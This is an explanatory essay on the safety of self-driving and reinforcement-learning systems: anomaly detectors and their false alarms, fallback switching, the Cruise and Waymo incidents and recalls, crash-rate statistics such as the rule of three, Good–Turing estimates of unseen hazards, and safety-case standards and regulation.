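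Suppose one ride in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those rides while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million rides, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar rides and 9,999 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. The illustrative fleet, with 500,000 rides a week, would make about 5,000 needless stops a week and still miss two or three unfamiliar rides. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one ordinary ride in 10,500.

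Limiting false alarms to even 1 per cent of rides is difficult, because a 15-minute ride contains 9,000 decisions. If 1 per cent of normal decisions exceeded the alarm threshold, each ride would produce about 90 false alarms. If false alarms were independent, flagging only 1 per cent of rides would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 900,000 decisions. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, which makes the target easier to meet. Averaging the score over a short period also helps, but it delays the alarm.

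### Detecting a change in time to prevent an accident

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a high AUROC means that a detector can prevent accidents.

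A simulated robot arm was trained to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. Its policy was then frozen and tested for 100 episodes in each of five changed environments. The box was twice as large in each dimension, 20 times as heavy, replaced by a sphere, placed near the table's edge, or moving at a constant speed. An episode counted as an accident if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

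The three detectors were a nearest-state distance, a network that predicts several steps ahead, and PEDM. All three trained only on normal episodes, and each had an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90.

To find out how early an alarm has to come, Haider and colleagues replayed each episode that had ended in an accident. They froze the arm one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on until freezing it prevented the accident. An alarm counted as a success only if it came by the last moment when freezing would have worked. On this measure, the three detectors caught 52, 55 and 65 per cent of cases and raised false alarms in 81 to 85 per cent of the cases that needed no intervention. The table shows the results for PEDM, the best of the three.

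| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by freezing the arm | AUROC | Caught in time (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98 | 98 |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43 | 56 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81 | 98 |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75 | 52 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29 | 100 |

The moving box is the clearest example of how a detector can have a high AUROC and still fail to warn in time. PEDM distinguished the moving box from normal operation almost perfectly, but it warned in time in only 29 per cent of cases, and freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents.

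These false-alarm rates can't be compared with the 1 per cent in the fleet example, because they come from environments that had really changed. A false alarm here means the situation was unfamiliar but harmless. With the box near the edge, for example, the arm still succeeded in 89 episodes. A detector that flags such episodes is working as designed, but a taxi that stopped for every harmless change would be little use.

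### Newer detectors

Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on a wider range of faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, when only 334 steps of the episode remained. Its threshold was the highest score recorded in a set of normal runs, which kept false alarms rare but made its warnings very late. A detector based on statistics from a short window of recent observations had an average AUROC of 0.839 and raised its alarm after 49 steps.

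Delayed observations were hard for every detector to identify, and the best AUROC was about 0.70. Each delayed observation looks normal because it was correct a few steps earlier. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes the software misplace every stationary object by about four metres.

The second study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026), compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten policies per task. Its new method reached an average AUROC of 0.958. With the threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps, the method flagged 12.8 per cent of normal steps, compared with 22 per cent for PEDM. At ten decisions a second, that is still more than one false alarm a second. With a stricter threshold, which about 5 per cent of normal steps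 exceeded, the alarm came an average of 11 steps after the fault. At the same decision rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 15 metres during that delay.

This is real progress, but the main comparison covered only the four faults that the team could adjust reliably in all six tasks, so it left out delayed observations. Part of the improvement came from comparing each score with what is normal at that point in an episode. A taxi ride has no standard course, so this correction may not work for driving.

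Other monitors predict harm directly, which could reduce alarms about unusual but harmless situations. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier on an agent's own estimates of future reward, using episodes labelled safe or unsafe. On three standard test problems, the classifier could predict violations about halfway through an episode. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) built a driving monitor that uses a policy's internal representations of other road users, the car and the map. In simulated driving, it predicted failures within the next two seconds with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a check on whether the policy's outputs stay consistent over time. The monitor remained useful on new routes.

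An AUROC of 0.833 means that the monitor ranks about one in six pairs of moments in the wrong order. Both monitors also learn from examples of failure, so these results do not show that they would recognise a new kind of failure.

### Whether anyone can guarantee detection

Machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argues that no detector of unfamiliar scenes can come with a guarantee. A detector works on a representation, a set of numbers that summarises the scene. Ordinary statistical methods can flag unfamiliar scenes if their numbers differ from those of familiar ones, but nobody can guarantee that the numbers will differ for a scene nobody has seen. The Tartu agent, for example, receives no object labels, so no detector that relies on its observations could distinguish a crouching child from a rubbish bin of the same size.

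Dietterich sees a similar difficulty in prediction, because a car has to anticipate the movements of toddlers, deer and people riding vehicles that came onto the market last month. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved, since a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know.

The forum poster who wrote about provably safe cars accepted this as a general claim but defended a narrower one, that engineers can still prove that a car will not cause crashes. Programmers can similarly prove that code is free of certain flaws, even though the proof won't stop an attacker from tricking an employee. Dietterich then proposed the description "provable safety modulo assumptions", which both accepted. Researchers would state every assumption and measure progress by how far they can shrink the list.

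This is a sensible way to read the guarantees in the earlier sections. Fulton and Platzer, for example, replaced the assumption that one particular model is right with the weaker assumption that at least one of several is. But the number of assumptions is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because a single one, such as "the detector misses nothing dangerous", can account for most of it. Dietterich's objection also applies to the narrower claim about causing crashes, because a car has to recognise a pedestrian before it can follow the rules about pedestrians.

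Dietterich, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also recommends that companies look for anomalies and near misses after deployment, find their causes and change the design. He adds that the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the team responsible for this work.

### Switching to the fallback

An alarm helps only if the fallback can still avoid the danger. A common rule is to forecast a short time ahead and switch to the fallback when the forecast includes an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that this rule can fail because of inertia and delays. In the earlier example of the stationary lorry, software that looks one second ahead would switch when the lorry is 15 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 37 km/h despite full braking.

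The car must switch to the fallback while it is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. In this example, it must be at least 28 metres from the lorry. Switching at the edge of this set is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can also take control from a policy that would have stayed safe. They use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that leaves the policy in control more often.

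The recoverable set also depends on a model, and an alarm about an unfamiliar situation is a reason to doubt that model. On an icy road, the car needs 64 metres to stop, so a switch at 28 metres is too late. Some systems then have no verified option left. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes driving software that checks each recovery manoeuvre before starting it. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes as a last resort, without the same assurance as a checked manoeuvre.

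### When stopping or pulling over does harm

A fallback can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later told US regulators that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape, but this taxi should have stayed where it was. Choosing the right fallback requires understanding the situation correctly, and a car is likely to misunderstand an unfamiliar one.

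On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis caused trouble by stopping. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 of them stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. The figure of 1,500 is hard to reconcile with Fortune (2025), which put Waymo's fleet in the city at "hundreds" of cars.

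People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that they successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm their choice, and according to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo said it received more requests than it could handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

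Asking for help works when cars need it at different times. If the illustrative fleet's 5,000 needless alarms were spread evenly over the week, they would come to about 30 an hour, which a small team could handle. But if 1,500 cars each ask a one-minute question at the same moment and 30 people answer, the last car waits 50 minutes. These staffing numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for its fleet. A safety case for a fallback has to cover both a single car using it and the whole fleet using it at once.

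During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could overload the same staff for a different reason.

### Learning again after a change

An agent could instead adapt to the new conditions, but this usually takes a great deal of training. Balloch and colleagues measured how much training agents needed in grid worlds of 64 squares. After the agents had learned a task, the researchers changed a rule without giving the agents any signal of the change. They compared PPO, a standard learning method, with two agents that also train inside a learned model of the world. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its model, and their own agent, WorldCloner, uses explicit rules. The table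 shows how many steps each agent needed in the changed world to recover.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, but its policy still needs up to a million steps to use the correction. At ten decisions a second, 530,000 steps would take about 15 hours of driving, and 2.25 million would take more than 60.

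Those steps are dangerous because the agent cannot see that the lava has become deadly and has to step into it to find out. With the settings in this experiment, WorldCloner registers a change only after the same prediction has failed at least twice in a row. If a car used the same rule and wrongly predicted that a manoeuvre was safe, it would have to crash at least twice before it started to adapt.

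An agent that avoids a danger can fail to learn that the danger has gone. DreamerV2 kept avoiding the lava, so it never discovered that the lava had become harmless. Some of the eleven exploration methods compared in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) also never found the new shortcut.

Agents built on large language models can adapt much faster because they can change their plans without retraining. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested such agents on computer tasks with unannounced changes. The models that adapted best, including GPT-5.5, took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns than on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 and the weaker Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, so success also depended on working out what had changed and revising the plan. One or two extra attempts is far fewer than a million,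 but a failed command on a computer is usually easier to undo than a failed manoeuvre in traffic.

A safer way to adapt is to add the new hazard to the simulator, retrain the policy there and test it before release. Training takes days, and the illustrative fleet would need another three weeks of crash-free driving to support a limit of two crashes per million rides. Until then, the cars have to avoid the affected streets or rely on the fallback.

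## What the road record shows and what regulators ask for

A company can also judge its cars by their record on the road. This requires no simulator or model of the world, so it avoids many of the assumptions in the earlier sections. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable city streets. But a crash rate does not reveal every problem. Waymo also recalled its cars in 2026 over problems involving a flooded road and freeway lanes that were closed to traffic.

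### The rule of three

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-np}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

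Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figures for the illustrative fleet, such as the 3,000 crash-free rides needed to support a limit of one crash per thousand rides.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

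Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

If the record includes one death, the 2.996 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. With two deaths, it rises to 578 million.

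Test distances that seemed impractical a few years ago are now achievable. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety engineer Phil Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. According to Waymo (2026), its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

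### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. Waymo uses these reports to count every driverless-car crash that hurt anyone, regardless of fault.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It raises this rate to include the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

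Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars belong to the human population, but a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one of Waymo's cars. Counting crashes per mile would therefore make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024.

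*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result. Researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

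| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
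| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's own crash rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but 54 per cent of the crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall comparison depends heavily on that city's benchmark. IIHS found a much smaller advantage for Waymo in San Francisco, but it counted a wider range of crashes and covered earlier years, so both figures can be right. The IIHS result for Austin comes from a small sample.

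As a rough check on the benchmark, if San Francisco's drivers were only as dangerous as those in Los Angeles and no injury crashes went unreported, human drivers would have had about 460 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's 183 would still be 60 per cent fewer. The choice of method affects the size of Waymo's advantage but is very unlikely to account for all of it.

The transport writer David Zipper argued in January that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than people (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get hardly any snow and that it cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at each hour.

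The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for measuring how a robotaxi service changes the number of people hurt in a city today, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

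There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes on city streets than the average driver. Two groups using different methods found about the same reduction, and one of them had no stake in the outcome.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It includes them in "serious injury or worse", where its cars had about three crashes compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The difference is too large to be luck. The 95 per cent range for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below 58.

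People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of crashes regardless of fault includes this one, even though no driving policy could have prevented it. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the national average of 1.09, and with more deaths the bound is higher.

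The fleet has therefore not passed Kalra and Paddock's test, although it has driven almost exactly the distance they calculated. The national average is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes freeways and country roads. A fair test would need the death rate from human driving on the same streets.

If Waymo's cars avoid deaths as well as they avoid serious injuries, their true death rate is far below the human one. This is plausible because the same collisions cause both, but it is still an inference. Koopman criticised Waymo for announcing that it was already saving lives when no one could yet know. The serious-injury figures have since made Waymo's claim more credible, but they don't confirm it.

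### From a flooded road to closed freeways

Waymo's failures in 2026 are useful evidence about how a driving system handles unfamiliar situations, but they cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the recall reports describe the behaviour of the whole system and do not identify how Waymo trained the software involved. In the US, a recall is a formal admission of a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update or a restriction on where the car may go.

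On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes a defect in which the car may slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping.

Better out-of-distribution detection would not obviously have helped, because the car had already recognised the water but did not respond correctly. That day, Waymo shrank the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and the permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote to ask for a description of it.

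One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into an active construction site. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

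These 13 entries led to a recall of 3,871 cars in June. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them correctly against other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo says it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

Cones are a familiar hazard, but the problem in the Bay Area may have been a combination of hazards. Swerving or changing lanes to avoid one hazard is sensible if the next lane is open, but a second hazard can make that move dangerous. Testing each hazard separately would not reveal this danger.

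The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. The rule of three assumes that miles are independent, so it can overstate how much a clean record proves. A million clean miles are much weaker evidence if the cars kept passing the same set of cones than if they passed many different ones.

Despite the June remedy, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the recall notice, reports that three cars drove into lanes marked closed by cones three days later. Sataua instead says three cars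 entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, which would put that incident before the update.

Another car then tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the entries were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had recurred after the corrective measures taken after 18 May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

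On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy by the end of the month and kept the cars off freeways. The second followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already updated the software on 6 November.

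The collision illustrates the difference between a state and an observation. An officer's order to stop still applies when a lorry hides the officer, so it remains part of the state even though the car can no longer observe it. A policy that responded only to the current observation would have no record of the order once the officer was hidden. Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether this is what went wrong.

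Waymo's school bus recall raises further doubts about how companies test their remedies. In December 2025, the company recalled cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but could set off again too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

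In both cases, a software update addressed the known incidents, but similar ones followed. Engineers need to test a fix on situations they did not use to design it, just as they need to test a new policy on trips that were not in its training data.

None of the closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury, so they do not raise the injury rate. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still drive repeatedly into places where people are working on foot. The DMV was right to treat the entries as dangerous, because if it had counted only injuries, it would have had to wait until someone was hurt to act.

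### New roads and new software

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so Waymo's 82 per cent figure applies only to surface streets. An overall crash rate can also be low despite a serious problem on a road type the cars rarely use, just as the policy in the earlier rain example met its limit only because few of its training episodes were wet.

Reweighting the old miles can correct for a new mix of roads if the fleet has driven enough on each, but it provides no evidence about roads the fleet has never driven on.

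Software updates create a similar difficulty. Reimer points out that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so the system driving today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. On the strictest reading, miles driven by earlier versions would not count toward a new version's record.

How much this matters depends on how rare the harm is. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes a week, and Waymo's cars have about three. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would show up within a week or two. For serious injuries, the human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a new version has a lower rate would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury, or three and a half weeks. The same test for deaths would take 16 months, but Waymo made at least two safety updates to its freeway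 driving between June and November.

Discarding the road record after every software update is too strict, because most of the software probably carries over from one version to the next. But deciding how much of the old record still applies requires an argument about what changed. Making a small correction to a map is different from retraining the policy, which can change decisions in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

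### Estimating hazards nobody has seen

Analysts can use the pattern of past events to estimate how often a fleet will meet new hazards, even though nobody can list those hazards in advance. Alan Turing devised this method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose engineers sort everything unusual that happens on the road into kinds, and kind $i$ occurs at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile. After $n$ miles, the chance that the fleet has never met kind $i$ is $e^{-n\lambda_i}$. The rate at which it will now meet new kinds is therefore

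$$u = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-n\lambda_i}$$

This sum includes kinds nobody has thought of, so nobody can calculate it directly. But the expected number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once, $N_1$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1] = \sum_i n\lambda_i\, e^{-n\lambda_i} = n\,u$$

The engineers can count $N_1$, so they can estimate $u$ as $N_1/n$. For example, if a fleet has met 270 kinds of event (an invented figure) exactly once each in 270 million miles, its engineers should expect about one new kind per million miles, or about four a week if the fleet drives 4 million miles a week.

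The estimate covers only how often new kinds of situation appear, not how dangerous they are. If one in a hundred killed somebody, they alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the average for American roads. A car that handled every familiar situation perfectly would then be little safer than a human driver. If the car slows down whenever its uncertainty is high, far fewer than one in a hundred should be fatal, so this fallback matters as much as how often new situations appear.

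The result also depends on how engineers define a kind. Grouping all 13 of Waymo's spring entries under "roadworks" gives one familiar kind that adds nothing to $N_1$, while separating them by the exact arrangement of signs and cones may give several kinds, some seen only once. Engineers should fix the categories before counting, and make them narrow enough that a car that has handled one example can be expected to handle the next. The count also omits events that neither the software nor the staff noticed.

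The method assumes that conditions stay the same. Moving to freeways or a snowy city changes the rates $\lambda_i$ and introduces kinds of hazard that previously had a rate of zero. Software updates are less of a problem here than for crash rates, because cones and floods appear on a street about equally often whichever version is driving. A company could therefore reuse its estimate of new hazards for a new policy while gathering fresh evidence on how that policy handles them.

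### What a safety case has to contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo describes its own as an explanation of the driving system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results. The company says it decides before release whether a software version is safe enough, then uses its crash record to check whether that process works.

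A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car will not enter a closed freeway lane more than once in ten million freeway miles". The argument divides this into smaller claims about detecting cones, choosing another route and stopping if no route exists. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as simulations, closed-track tests or recorded trips. The company also has to state its assumptions, for example that it receives notice of planned closures. For a learned policy, the proofs and tests in the earlier sections could serve as evidence, but the company would need to support the conditions of each one separately.

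Two voluntary standards set out much of what developers should cover. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm caused by a design or performance that is inadequate for the situation, rather than by a fault. Waymo's flooded-road incident fits, because the car detected the water and behaved as its software allowed.

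The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design, and test that the known hazardous scenarios no longer pose an unreasonable risk. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through methods such as randomised simulation and long road tests, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate are useful here. After release, developers must watch for hazards they missed and deal with them.

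UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers the safety case itself. Koopman was the main author of the original draft. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

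UL 4600 relies heavily on safety performance indicators to address unknown hazards. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If a case claims that cars recognise closed ramps, the indicator could be the number of times a car drives past a closure sign. When that number exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the system or the argument even if nobody was hurt. An indicator like this would have counted the Phoenix entries in April, whereas an injury rate included none of the closed-lane incidents.

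This approach suits an open world because evidence from the road can refute the safety case. Its weakness is that developers choose the claims, indicators and thresholds. They are unlikely to have an indicator for a hazard no one has imagined, so they also need general indicators, such as unexplained hard braking or requests for remote help.

The UN rules are legally binding in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union but not the US. In those countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Because this requirement doesn't cover unforeseeable collisions, the regulation also requires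 manufacturers to have a process for monitoring incidents after sale, reporting critical ones and closing safety gaps.

A broader UN regulation is meant to cover vehicles with no driver. The draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026 combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Of the approaches described here, it comes closest to requiring by law what UL 4600 recommends.

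American federal regulators have traditionally dealt with unknown hazards after they appear in vehicles on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and press for recalls. States can add their own controls, as California did when it restricted Waymo's freeway permit.

This system can react quickly. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and California acted within days of the last freeway entries. But the system depends on regulators learning about problems that cause no crash, and the federal reporting order covers only crashes. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was at the wheel. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, but not for Zoox or any other operator. It concluded that current data are inadequate to monitor a large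 expansion of driverless cars.
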